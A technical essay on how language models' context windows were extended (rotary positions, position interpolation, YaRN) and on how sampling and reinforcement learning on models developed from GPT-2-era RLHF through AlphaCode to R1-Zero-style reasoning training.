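Relative schemes, which date from 2018, represent the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions. Google's T5, for example, adds a learned number to each attention score that depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

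Rotary position embedding, from 2021, produces relative distances by rotation. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. A pair (x₀, x₁) at position m becomes

(x₀ cos mθ − x₁ sin mθ, x₀ sin mθ + x₁ cos mθ)

When a query at position m meets a key at position n, this pair contributes to the score

(q₀k₀ + q₁k₁) · cos((m − n)θ) + (q₀k₁ − q₁k₀) · sin((m − n)θ)

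Only the distance m − n appears, so tokens at positions 5 and 3 interact exactly as they would at positions 1,005 and 1,003. Each pair of coordinates rotates at its own speed, θⱼ = 10,000^(−2j/d), where d is the head size and j numbers the pairs from 0. With a head size of 128, the fastest pair completes a circle every 6.3 tokens, and the slowest takes about 54,000.

The formula gives an angle for any position, so a rotary model never runs out of rows, but it still fails on long texts. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied Meta's LLaMA, which has rotary positions and a window of 2,048 tokens. On longer texts, the model's perplexity rose above 1,000, about as bad as an untrained model's. LLaMA could not answer a question at position 3,000 even when the answer was at position 2,900.

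The slow pairs are a likely cause. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) points out that some pairs never complete a circle within the training length. At LLaMA's head size and window, 23 of the 64 pairs fall short. Longer texts turn them to angles that never came up in training, and training did not keep the scores reasonable there. When Chen and colleagues fitted score curves that stayed roughly between −1 and 1 inside the window, the curves could exceed 8,000 outside it.

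### Published windows, 2019 to 2026

LLaMA (2023) had a context window no longer than that of GPT-3 (2020). Open models' windows grew after that. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025), a survey, lists several Chinese models from 2023 with far longer windows, and DeepSeek had reached 128,000 tokens by *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024). More recent examples are Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a reasoning model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which has a million-token context according to its title.

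| Year | Model | Window in tokens | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 1,024 | OpenAI's code |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 | OpenAI's paper |
| 2023 | LLaMA | 2,048 | Chen and colleagues, at Meta |
| 2023 | Llama 2 | 4K | Peng and colleagues |
| June 2023 | ChatGLM2 | 32K | *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* |
| December 2023 | InternLM2 | 200K | *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* |
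| June 2024 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 128K | DeepSeek |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 128K | DeepSeek |
| 2026 | MAI-Thinking-1 | 256K | Microsoft AI |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 | 1 million | DeepSeek |

A published context window is the length a model accepts, which can be longer than any sequence it trained on. For example, the survey gives InternLM2's longest training length as 32K tokens, less than a sixth of its window.

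### Position interpolation

Chen and colleagues found a cheap way to extend a rotary model. Instead of letting positions run past the trained range, they squeezed the longer range into the old one:

new position = old position × (old window / new window)

To extend LLaMA from 2,048 tokens to 32,768, Chen and colleagues divided every position by 16. Token 32,000 then gets the angles that token 2,000 used to get, and neighbouring tokens are a sixteenth of a position apart. These fractional positions are new to the model, but they lie between positions it was trained on. Chen and colleagues calculated that the bound on the error in the attention scores is about 600 times tighter than without the change.

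The model still needs a little training to adapt to the closer spacing. Chen and colleagues tested how far back LLaMA could find a five-digit number hidden in meaningless text. After 200 training steps, the 7B model could find it across the full 32,768 tokens, though they used a generous standard, counting a distance as covered if at least one attempt in five succeeded. Without rescaling the positions, 10,000 steps of training on longer texts extended the usable range only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

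They also measured perplexity on books. The original 7B model scored 7.20 with 2,048 tokens of context, and the extended one scored 6.77 with 32,768, so it made some use of the additional text. The extended model did worse than the original on short tasks. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fell from 76.1% to 64.7%, though scores on other tests fell by much less.

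At almost the same time, a blogger called kaiokendev published the same idea, extending a window from 2,000 tokens to 8,000.

### YaRN

Dividing all positions by 16 also slows the fast pairs, which the model uses to tell neighbouring tokens apart. YaRN treats each pair according to how many circles it completes within the original window. For Llama models, Peng and colleagues chose these limits:

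- fewer than 1 circle: slow the pair down by the full factor, as in position interpolation
- more than 32 circles: leave it alone
- in between: use a weighted mixture of the two speeds

For the original LLaMA, the method leaves 17 pairs unchanged, slows 23 fully and slows the other 24 partly. YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by a constant, about 1.6 for a sixteenfold extension, which shifts attention weight toward the highest-scoring tokens. Peng and colleagues chose the constant by testing which value gave the lowest perplexity.

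"YaRN: Efficient Context Window Extension of Large Language Models" extended Llama 2 from 4K tokens to 64K in 400 training steps, and to 128K in another 200. The training texts were never longer than 64K, but on ten long mathematical documents, the 7B model's perplexity still fell from 2.45 at 64K to 2.37 at 128K. The extension took 384 A100-hours, or two days on one machine with eight GPUs.

YaRN reduced performance on short tasks less than position interpolation did. When LLaMA 7B was extended to 32K, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 35.7% to 30.0% with YaRN and to 25.9% with position interpolation, which is close to guessing. Extending Llama 2 7B to 128K with YaRN lowered the score by 2.1 points.

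### DeepSeek-V3's two stages

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the V3 base model, whose context window it had extended in this way. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek pretrained V3 on sequences of at most 4K tokens, applied YaRN, and then trained it on longer sequences in two stages.

| Stage | Sequence length | Steps | Sequences per step | Tokens, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
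| Pretraining | 4K | not given | up to 15,360 | 14.8 trillion |
| First extension | 32K | 1,000 | 1,920 | 63 billion |
| Second extension | 128K | 1,000 | 480 | 63 billion |

DeepSeek changed only the small positional key that all heads share, because the compressed vectors in latent attention contain no positional information. The two extensions used 119,000 GPU-hours, about 4% of V3's total and slightly more than R1-Zero's RL run used. Afterwards, V3 could find a sentence hidden anywhere in a text of up to 128K tokens.

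R1-Zero did not need all of that window. Before DeepSeek doubled the cap on response length, the window from the first extension would have been almost long enough, falling short only by the length of the prompt. The higher cap required the second extension.

Experiments by Microsoft AI suggest that extending the context window can take even less compute. Using small models, Microsoft AI compared training on a trillion tokens at 128K with training on a trillion at 32K and then about 100 billion at 256K. The resulting models predicted code equally well at 128K. Most of the improvement at 256K came in the first 1% to 10% of the extension steps. Microsoft AI infers that the model already has the abilities it needs for long texts and only has to adjust to the new positions.

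### Could a laboratory have extended GPT-3?

Position interpolation needed no new hardware and only a small change to the code. But it was designed for rotary position embeddings, which did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-3.

A learned table can be stretched too. To go from 2,048 positions to 32,768, a developer would place the old rows 16 positions apart and fill the gaps with weighted averages of the rows on either side. Chen and colleagues note that researchers had interpolated the learned positions of the Vision Transformer, an image model, in this way by up to a factor of four. They expect something similar to work for language models with learned tables, but did not test it. A factor of four would extend GPT-3's window from 2,048 tokens to 8,192.

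If GPT-3 had adapted as quickly as LLaMA, a thousand training steps at Chen and colleagues' settings would have been enough. Those steps process 4.2 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the 300 billion in GPT-3's pretraining. The training would also have required fitting 32,768-token sequences in memory without FlashAttention, which was possible but slower.

A developer starting a new model had other choices. Transformer-XL (2019) reads a text in segments and lets each segment attend to stored results from the previous one, using relative positions. ALiBi (2021) lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens, in place of a position table. A model trained with it on short texts can run on somewhat longer ones. Chen and colleagues count Transformer-XL among recurrent designs, which they criticise for giving access only to a lossy, compressed version of earlier text.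 Peng and colleagues cite evidence that no position scheme, including ALiBi, generalises to texts much longer than those in training.

However, the obvious approach, continuing to train on longer texts, might have discouraged a laboratory. Without interpolation, Chen and colleagues gained only 512 tokens of context after 10,000 steps. A team that got the same result could have concluded that a long window required pretraining from the start. That team would have lacked the idea of interpolation, and faster GPUs would only have made its failed experiment cheaper.

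### Accepting a long text and using it

A model may accept 32,768 tokens without being able to use them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Longer Context, Deeper Thinking* that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which supports 32K tokens, often failed to find a hidden sentence in texts of that length.

Finding a sentence is also easier than reasoning about a text. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) tracked Qwen2.5-7B while its developers extended its window from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. Retrieval improved steadily, but accuracy stayed around 10% on a reasoning task in which the model had to rank two people using facts from the text. Guessing would give 50%, so the model may often have failed to give a usable answer, and the low score is not a clean measure of reasoning. The model did well on a calculation task even before the extension.

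The tests behind most claims about long windows, in which a model must find a number or sentence hidden in a long text, are therefore a minimum requirement. A model that fails them at 32K tokens cannot be relied on to look back over that much of its own work, but passing them does not show that it can reason over that distance.

### Does a better window lead to better reasoning?

Yang and colleagues tested this directly, though they used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions, instead of RL. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has an 8K window, and made versions with different effective context lengths, meaning the length over which a model can use information. They did this by multiplying the base in the rotary formula, the 10,000 in the example above, which slows most pairs down. Then they trained every version on the same solutions written by DeepSeek-R1.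 One set contained solutions of up to 8K tokens and the other contained solutions of 8K to 16K.

| Base multiplied by | Effective length | Hidden-sentence score at 32K | MATH500 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9K | 0 | 54.8% |
| 4 | 21K | 3.8 | 57.0% |
| 8 | 29K | 58.3 | 57.7% |
| 16 | 32K | 77.1 | 59.4% |
| 32 | 21K | 58.9 | 57.9% |
| 64 | 17K | 35.0 | 57.8% |

MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems. The scores are averages of the results from the two training sets. The version with the longest effective length did best after training, although before training it had scored 17.3%, below the original's 24.4%. It also wrote shorter responses afterwards, averaging about 9,100 tokens instead of 12,100.

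The version with an effective length of 17K got about two thirds of the best version's gain, and the 29K version did no better. Both lengths cover the longest training solutions. Perhaps a model mainly needs an effective length that covers the responses it learns from. The differences among the extended versions are small enough that they could be partly due to chance.

The largest improvement was in Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which has a window of only 4K. Without an extension, it scored 15.0% on AIME problems after fine-tuning. Multiplying the base by 16 before fine-tuning raised the score to 26.7%, and also mixing in weights from a model with a million-token window raised it to 28.0%. The average response grew from 6,900 tokens to 16,200 and then 21,600. All three are well beyond the original 4K, so the result shows how much reasoning past the trained window hurts accuracy. It is weaker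 evidence about the effect of going from 32K to 128K.

An even longer window did not always improve reasoning. The model with the million-token window reasoned worse than some mixtures of it with an ordinary 32K model. Yang and colleagues also compared public reasoning models. Those with 128K windows averaged 49.5% on AIME, and those with 32K windows averaged 43.3%. But each group had only four models, scores in the 128K group ranged from 14.7% to 74.7%, and the models were trained on different data.

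These results may not carry over to RL. Fine-tuning on R1's solutions trains a model on thousands of tokens of another model's reasoning from the first step, whereas in RL the model learns from its own responses, which may start short and grow during training. Microsoft AI extended MAI-Thinking-1 to 256K before RL, but chose a longer and more compute-intensive extension than seemed necessary from its tests because the effect of context length on later training was "less well characterized".

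### Looking back over one's own reasoning

A test with a hidden sentence puts the important fact at an arbitrary place in a text that someone else wrote. A model in the middle of a long solution mostly needs its latest steps and the problem at the beginning, and it can repeat an earlier result to bring it closer. That makes writing a long solution easier in one way, but the model also has to keep writing sensibly, and its own mistakes become part of the text it continues from.

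Yang and colleagues describe both kinds of failure in reasoning models. Some responses repeated one word until they ran out of space. In others, the model got the problem wrong late in the solution. For example, one problem chained two functions, f and g, with f outermost, but the model ended up analysing a chain with g outermost. Wrong answers also tended to be longer than right ones, often over 10,000 tokens. This is weaker evidence of a context problem, because hard problems lead to both long responses and wrong answers.

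Going past the trained length may hurt reasoning more than retrieval, because the latest steps of a long solution are at the end, where models seem to struggle most. In Microsoft AI's question-answering test, models had the most trouble with information near the end of an overlong text, probably because those positions were unfamiliar.

RL could fix some of this by itself, because it rewards responses that stay coherent long enough to reach a correct answer. A developer could also start with responses that fit a short window and extend the window once they begin to hit the limit. R1-Zero's run didn't test either possibility, because DeepSeek had already extended V3's context window to 128K tokens before the RL began.

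## Sampling and RL on language models before these tools, 2019-2022

Before FlashAttention and vLLM existed, OpenAI and DeepMind generated text in bulk from language models for RL and to search for correct answers. Their projects are the best direct evidence of what the older software could do.

### RL for style, summaries and instructions

The best-known RL projects of the period trained models to write text that people liked. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used RL from human feedback (RLHF) and the PPO algorithm to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In one task, the model read 32 to 64 tokens from a book and added 24 more in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. In another, it read up to 500 tokens of a news article or Reddit post and wrote a summary of up to 75 tokens. Each run used two million responses, so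 even a summarization run generated at most 150 million tokens.

Human labelling delayed these runs more visibly than GPUs did. Ziegler and colleagues had people compare responses during training, and the program paused whenever the labellers fell behind. The researchers concluded that the quality of the human data was probably the limiting factor.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) moved to GPT-3-style models with up to 6.7 billion weights. The models summarised Reddit posts of up to 512 tokens in fewer than 48 tokens, and each run used a million summaries. RL on the largest model took about 320 GPU-days, which they list as a limitation. That is 28 GPU-seconds per summary, or less than two tokens a second per GPU. R1-Zero averaged an estimated 58 to 175 tokens a second per GPU, with a far larger model.

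Generation probably took up little of those 28 seconds. If a V100 wrote only eight summaries at a time, with 32-bit weights, its memory bandwidth would allow one summary every 0.2 seconds. Even with software ten times slower, generation would have taken less than a tenth of the total. Much of the rest probably went on the updates, since the trainer went over each batch four times and PPO's second model was as large as the one writing the summaries.

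Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3 itself, at sizes up to 175 billion weights, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They used 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers and called the resulting models InstructGPT. People preferred even the 1.3-billion-weight version to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion weights. The RL stage used 256,000 responses, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Each prompt and its response had to fit together in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, so the stage covered at most 524 million tokens.

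A small laboratory could run this kind of training too. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes experiments on GPT-2 small, some using Ziegler and colleagues' method, with Hugging Face's code and sequences of 40 tokens. Each run took about five days on two V100s. If each of its 4,500 "epochs" was one batch of 512 sequences, a run covered 92 million tokens, or about 107 tokens per second per GPU. The GPUs' memory bandwidth would allow far faster generation from a model that small, so here too generation can't have been the main limit unless the code was very inefficient.

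### Why short responses made generation cheap

In Ziegler and colleagues' style task, every continuation was 24 tokens long, so each needed only 24 decoding steps and static batching wasted no time waiting for longer samples. In the summarisation tasks, most of the text was in the prompt, which the GPU processes in parallel. PPO also trained on each batch of generated text four times, so it needed less new text per update.

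We estimate that sampling one batch of 1,024 continuations takes about 1.3 seconds on a 32 GB V100, and training on it takes about ten times as long. The continuations and their prompts need at most 17 GB of cache, which fits on the chip alongside the model. Each decoding step reads about 18 GB and takes 20 milliseconds, so all 24 steps take about half a second. Processing the prompts takes another 0.8 seconds at the chip's peak rate. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so four passes over the batch take 13 seconds.

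The second row of this table shows the same calculation for 960-token responses, which, with a 64-token prompt, would fill GPT-2's context window. The caches would then need about seven V100s.

| Response length | Generation, GPU-seconds | Updates, GPU-seconds | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 tokens | 1.3 | 13 | 9% |
| 960 tokens | 122 | 156 | 44% |

Real code would fall short of these limits, probably by more in decoding than in the updates. The estimate also leaves out the reward model. But it shows why a team working with 24-token responses had little reason to write a fast generator, and why that would have changed well before responses grew as long as R1-Zero's.

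Stiennon and colleagues restricted the length of their summaries because people's judgment of a summary depends partly on how long it is, and they wanted to keep that effect small. The context window had room for longer summaries. Their models had 2,048 positions, and a post with its summary used at most about 560 of them. The idea of using RL on longer responses was in print by 2020, when they wrote that they expected human feedback to be "particularly important for generating long samples". Their reason was that a model trained only to imitate tends to go wrong as its own text accumulates.

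### A hundred solutions per problem

OpenAI came closer to reasoning RL with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), although the project used no RL. The team collected 8,500 grade-school math problems and fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion weights on written solutions. Even the 6B model did better when it wrote out the steps, solving 20.6% of the test problems with a full solution and 5.2% when it had to give the answer directly.

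They then had the fine-tuned model write 100 solutions, each at most 400 tokens long, to each of the 7,500 training problems. A program marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. This produced 750,000 marked solutions and at most 300 million tokens for each model they sampled.

Cobbe and colleagues used the marks to train a verifier, a second model that estimates how likely a solution is to be correct. At test time, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. With this method, the 6B model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175B model that wrote a single solution.

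Reasoning RL would have used the same marks to update the model that wrote the solutions. The project had a set of problems with known answers, could mark solutions automatically, and could generate many solutions per problem. It also had the expertise, since John Schulman, who had led the work on PPO, was a co-author. But Cobbe and colleagues trained the solution-writing model for only two passes over the data, because with more training its solutions became too alike and the chance that at least one of 100 was right fell sharply.

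They also ran into a limit on sampling that faster hardware would not have removed. Accuracy rose as they sampled up to about 400 solutions for the verifier to choose from, then fell as they went up to 3,200. A larger sample was more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier rated highly.

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" (2021) said that language models had no mechanism to correct their own errors, and that solutions which went off course "quickly become unrecoverable". A researcher who believed this had a reason to sample many short solutions instead of letting one run for thousands of tokens, as later reasoning models did.

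### A million programs per problem

DeepMind's AlphaCode used sampling on a much larger scale. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, trained five models with 300 million to 41 billion weights to write programs for programming contests. They drew a million programs from each model for each of 117 validation problems. The system discarded the programs that failed the example tests in the problem statement, about 99% of them, then grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted at most ten.

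The solve rate rose slowly with more samples. Before grouping, the largest model solved 16.9% of the problems with a thousand samples each and 31.8% with a million. Li and colleagues warn that improving the solve rate takes exponentially more samples and that the compute required soon becomes prohibitive. Unlike the teams doing RL on summaries, they treated generation speed as a central concern and designed their models around it.

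One choice was to split the model into a shallow encoder, which reads the problem in parallel, and a deep decoder, which writes the program. The other was multi-query attention, which shrinks the KV cache. The larger models used more than one key-value head. The 41B model, for example, had 48 query heads and 16 key-value heads, much as in the later grouped-query attention.

Li and colleagues measured both choices on models with about 1.15 billion weights. The third column below shows how long a million programs for each of the 117 problems would take at the speeds they measured.

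| Design | Programs per TPU-second | Time for 117 million programs | Problems solved, 10,000 samples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | 4.74 | 286 TPU-days | 17.3% |
| Decoder only | 1.23 | 1,100 TPU-days | 18.5% |
| Standard multi-head attention | 0.37 | 3,660 TPU-days | 17.0% |

On 256 chips, AlphaCode's design would finish a large test in little more than a day, while the version with standard attention would take about two weeks. The slower version could still have run, but a team using it would probably have run fewer large tests. The speedup came from redesigning the model, years before most open models had a similar design.

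### How AlphaCode compares with R1-Zero

AlphaCode's programs could be up to 768 tokens long, so one model's 117 million programs contained at most 90 billion tokens. Most of the programs were probably much shorter. The median human solution in the dataset has 606 characters, which is 150 to 300 tokens if a token covers two to four characters of code. At that length, one model generated roughly 18 to 35 billion tokens, and all five models together generated 90 to 180 billion. R1-Zero generated an estimated 21 to 64 billion in its whole RL run.

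| Project | Largest model | Tokens per response, at most | Responses | Total tokens, at most | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, story continuations (2019) | 774M | 24 | 2 million | 48 million | – |
| GPT-2, summaries (2019) | 774M | 75 | 2 million | 150 million | – |
| Reddit summaries (2020) | 6.7B | 48 | 1 million | 48 million | 320 GPU-days |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 175B | 2,048 with prompt | 256,000 | 524 million with prompts | – |
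| GPT-2 small (published 2024) | 117M | 40 | 2.3 million | 92 million | 5 days on two V100s |
| Grade-school mathematics (2021) | 175B | 400 | 750,000 | 300 million | – |
| AlphaCode, per model (2022) | 41B | 768 | 117 million | 90 billion | 286 TPU-days for the 1B model |
| R1-Zero (2025) | 671B | 65,536 | 5.3 million | 211 billion | 198 hours on 512 H800s |

A large laboratory could therefore generate as many tokens in 2022 as R1-Zero needed in 2025. But AlphaCode's tokens were easier to produce. A 768-token program takes 768 sequential decoding steps, while a response at R1-Zero's final length limit takes 65,536. AlphaCode's caches also stayed small. Its weights did not change during sampling, so no chip had to wait for an update or for the slowest response in a batch.

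Li and colleagues used GOLD, an offline form of RL, to train AlphaCode. Offline here means that the model learned only from programs that people had written. DeepMind could have rewarded the model's own programs automatically, because the dataset included tests for over 13,000 training problems.

That reward would have been rare, because on average only 0.73% of the 41B model's programs passed even the example tests. If the rate were the same for every problem, about 11% of 16-program groups would contain at least one program that passed. The rate varied widely between problems, so the true share would have been lower. DeepMind had the capacity to make up for this by sampling more, but the model would have learned nothing from most of the tokens.

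### Game-playing systems

Researchers who built RL systems for games had already worked out how to keep many generating machines and a central learner busy at once. In DeepMind's IMPALA (2018), machines called actors played games and sent their experience to a learner, which sent back new weights. The actors' weights were always slightly out of date, so the learner multiplied each contribution by a capped ratio of probabilities, much like the ratio now used to correct for disagreement between generator and trainer. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, also played its games on different machines from those that updated the network. A game took about 20,000 consecutive decisions, but rewards arrived during play, so the learner could train on segments of unfinished games. A chain of thought, by contrast, is rewarded only after its final answer. OpenAI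 Five's memory of a game also had a fixed size, so a late move took no more computation than an early one. Language-model teams could learn a lot about distributed training from its developers, who had not had to handle a growing KV cache.

### Did anyone try longer responses?

None of these projects used RL on responses of several thousand tokens. The RL projects used short responses, and the two that sampled most heavily did not train the model on its own samples. So we cannot infer from their results how such a run would have gone on the older software, or at what response length it would have become too slow to be worth continuing.

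The published record does not show whether a laboratory tried reasoning RL and gave up for lack of speed or memory. These papers describe no such attempt, but that is weak evidence, because researchers seldom publish experiments they abandon early, and companies have commercial reasons to keep them private. Brown, in recalling OpenAI's early work on RL for language models, does not say how long the responses were.

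An account of an abandoned run would support the idea of an infrastructure barrier only if it explained why the developers stopped. A team with slow generation and a weak base model might have run out of patience or budget before collecting enough correct answers to tell which one caused the failure.

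## Reasoning RL with short responses

The early projects do not show how much a model could have learned from reasoning RL with responses short enough for the context windows of the time. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 help answer this. They used modern GPUs and software, but some kept responses to lengths that a laboratory could have handled years earlier.

### Training inside a 4,000-token window

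Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba base model for mathematics that has a context window of about 4,000 tokens. They used a modified version of GRPO on the harder problems in the MATH training set. The run took 27 hours on eight A100s, or 216 GPU-hours, compared with about 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero on newer GPUs. During testing, the model could write at most 3,000 tokens per problem.

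| Test | Before RL, with template | Before RL, no template | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 20.0% | 43.3% |
| AMC (an easier contest) | 38.6% | 45.8% | 62.7% |
| MATH500 | 50.6% | 69.0% | 80.0% |
| Average of five tests | 26.5% | 38.2% | 51.4% |

A template is fixed wording that surrounds each problem in the prompt. The base model did better without one, so almost half of the average gain may only recover ability that the template had suppressed. (The paper prints the AIME score without a template as 0.2%, but its average works out only if the score is 20%.)

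The AIME gain is also less certain than it looks. The 2024 contest has 30 problems, so a score of 43.3% is 13 correct answers, with one attempt per problem. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang et al., 2025) trained the same base model with a similar method. The trained model scored 40.0% in a single run through the contest but averaged only 24.0% over 32 runs. The base model had averaged 8.6%, so the gain in the more reliable 32-run average was about 15 points.

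Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO itself may have caused part of the growth in response length throughout R1-Zero's training, which had made length look essential to the model's progress. GRPO divides each response's effect on the model by the response's length. If two wrong responses both have an advantage of −1, the advantage per token is −0.001 for a 1,000-token response and −0.00025 for a 4,000-token one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When they removed this division and the division by the group's standard deviation, a small Qwen model wrote much shorter wrong answers and was just as accurate.

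### Weaker base models

Zeng and colleagues ran RL on ten base models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. They drew their problems, about 8,000 for each run, from MATH and GSM8K, OpenAI's set of grade-school math problems. Both sets date from 2021, so suitable problems with known answers existed before FlashAttention. The table gives scores before and after RL for seven of the models, with AIME scores averaged over 32 runs.

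| Base model | Grade-school problems | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (first version) | 21.2% → 75.0% | 4.2% → 15.8% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7% → 79.2% | 13.6% → 23.0% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 28.4% → 78.5% | 19.4% → 39.6% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.7% → 49.5% | 15.8% → 34.4% | 0.3% → 0.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 78.6% → 92.0% | 43.6% → 70.6% | 0.5% → 13.1% |
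| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.5% → 90.2% | 63.6% → 80.2% | 8.6% → 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.9% → 95.9% | 68.6% → 82.4% | 4.5% → 27.2% |

The weakest models improved greatly on grade-school problems but hardly at all on AIME. These gains did not require very long responses. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses, for example, grew from around 300 tokens to over 1,200 within 80 training iterations, which would still fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token window. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the largest average gain of the ten models, from 37.2% to 59.5% over six tests, and was the only one whose responses did not become notably longer.

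Some of the improvement on easy problems probably comes from RL quickly teaching base models to follow instructions and stop after answering, which they often fail to do, rather than from better reasoning. But RL also enabled at least one model to solve problems that it had rarely or never solved. Zeng and colleagues measured the share of AIME and AMC problems that Mistral-Small-24B solved at least once in up to 128 attempts. The trained version stayed 13 to 30 percentage points ahead of the base model, however many attempts they allowed.

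Several runs failed for reasons unrelated to speed or memory. Mistral-7B did worse when trained on harder problems. On the hardest set, it rarely earned a reward, wrote longer and longer responses, and stopped improving. Llama-3.1-8B's training broke down when Zeng and colleagues penalised answers outside a required format, because many correct solutions lost reward.

They also tested the usual practice before R1 of fine-tuning a model on written solutions before starting RL. Mistral-Small-24B started higher after fine-tuning on short solutions, but it ended lower than when RL began from the base model. More fine-tuning made the final result worse. A laboratory in 2021 would probably have fine-tuned first, as OpenAI did in its grade-school project, and might have underestimated RL as a result.

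### Where a length limit costs accuracy

Even R1-Zero did not write very long solutions to ordinary problems. When Liu and colleagues gave it 500 MATH problems, its correct responses averaged about 5,000 characters, compared with 620 for its base model, V3. At two to four characters per token, 5,000 characters is about 1,200 to 2,500 tokens, so many of these responses would have fit in GPT-3's context window. However, wrong responses were longer, averaging about 8,200 characters, and the averages leave out responses that hit the length limit.

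A larger token window helps more on harder problems. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), a paper on training models to judge how confident they should be, compares windows of 4,000 and 16,000 tokens for a model with 30 billion weights. With the larger window in both training and testing, the AIME score rose from 27.3% to 39.0%. The average over all the tests, which included easier mathematics and general knowledge, improved only slightly.

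A short limit hurts a model most if it has learned to reason at length. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's solutions. Liu and colleagues measured its AIME score at 10.0% with 3,000 tokens and 33.3% with 8,000. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, measured 54.4% with 32,000. Liu and colleagues' own model scored 43.3% with 3,000 tokens because it had learned to finish within the limit. Cutting off a long-reasoning model therefore exaggerates how much a short limit lowers scores, since a model trained under the limit can adapt to it.

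Luo, Tan and colleagues raised the cap on response length in stages when training DeepScaleR (2025). They started from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1-Distill, which had already learned to write long chains of thought. The model card, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, lists the hardware and the AIME 2024 scores for the stages.

| Training steps | Cap in tokens | Hardware | AIME before | AIME after |
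|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1,040 | 8K | 8 A100s | 22.9% | 33% |
| 1,040 to 1,520 | 16K | 32 A100s | 33% | 38% |
| after 1,520 | 24K | 32 A100s | 38% | 43% |

The card gives 43% for the end of the 16K stage but 38% for the start of the next stage. The table uses 38% for both, which matches *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, a later model card from the same team.

The table overstates the 8K stage's contribution by placing half of the total gain there. Luo and colleagues report 28.8% for the starting model in their overall comparison, about six points more than it scored under the 8K cap. Over half of the first stage's ten-point gain may therefore have come from the model learning to finish within the cap. Measured from 28.8%, the model gained about 4 points in the 8K stage and 10 in the two longer ones.

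The team's larger programming model, DeepCoder-14B, adapted in the opposite way, by writing longer responses. The team trained it with caps of 16K and then 32K tokens, and left responses that hit the cap out of the update instead of counting them as failures. With 32K tokens, it scored 57.9% on a programming test, compared with 53.0% for its starting model. With only 16K, it scored 45.6%, below the starting model's 50.2%, because the limit cut off more of its responses than of the starting model's.

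Many short attempts do not match one long attempt on competition math problems. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning RL training, scored 9.3% on AIME 2024. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised the score to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with one attempt. DeepSeek's explanation is that separate attempts cannot build on one another. The two models differ in other ways, so the gap is not due to response length alone.

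### Long reasoning in short chunks

Aghajohari and colleagues found a way to train long reasoning without a long context window. In their method, Delethink, the model writes in chunks and loses sight of most of its earlier text between them. They call a model that reasons in this way a Markovian thinker, after the mathematical term for a process whose next step depends only on its present state. With their main settings, one response proceeds as follows:

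1. The model reads the problem and writes up to 8,192 tokens. If it finishes, the response ends there.
2. Otherwise the program clears the KV cache and builds a new prompt from the problem, the first 100 tokens of the response and the latest 4,096.
3. The model reads this prompt in one parallel pass and writes up to 4,096 more tokens.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the model finishes or has written five chunks.
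5. The checker marks the final answer, and every chunk of the response gets the same advantage.

The program keeps the first 100 tokens because they may contain a plan. Apart from the repeated text, the longest possible response is

total tokens = C + (I − 1) · (C − m)

where C is the chunk size, I the number of chunks and m the number of tokens carried over. With five chunks, that gives 8,192 + 4 × 4,096 = 24,576 tokens. Allowing 23 chunks would give about 98,000 tokens, with no more memory per response.

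The model has to put whatever it will need later into the part of each chunk that carries over to the next. RL can teach this because a response that loses an important result is less likely to end in a correct answer. The trainer also treats each chunk as a separate short sequence, so the update doesn't need a long context window either.

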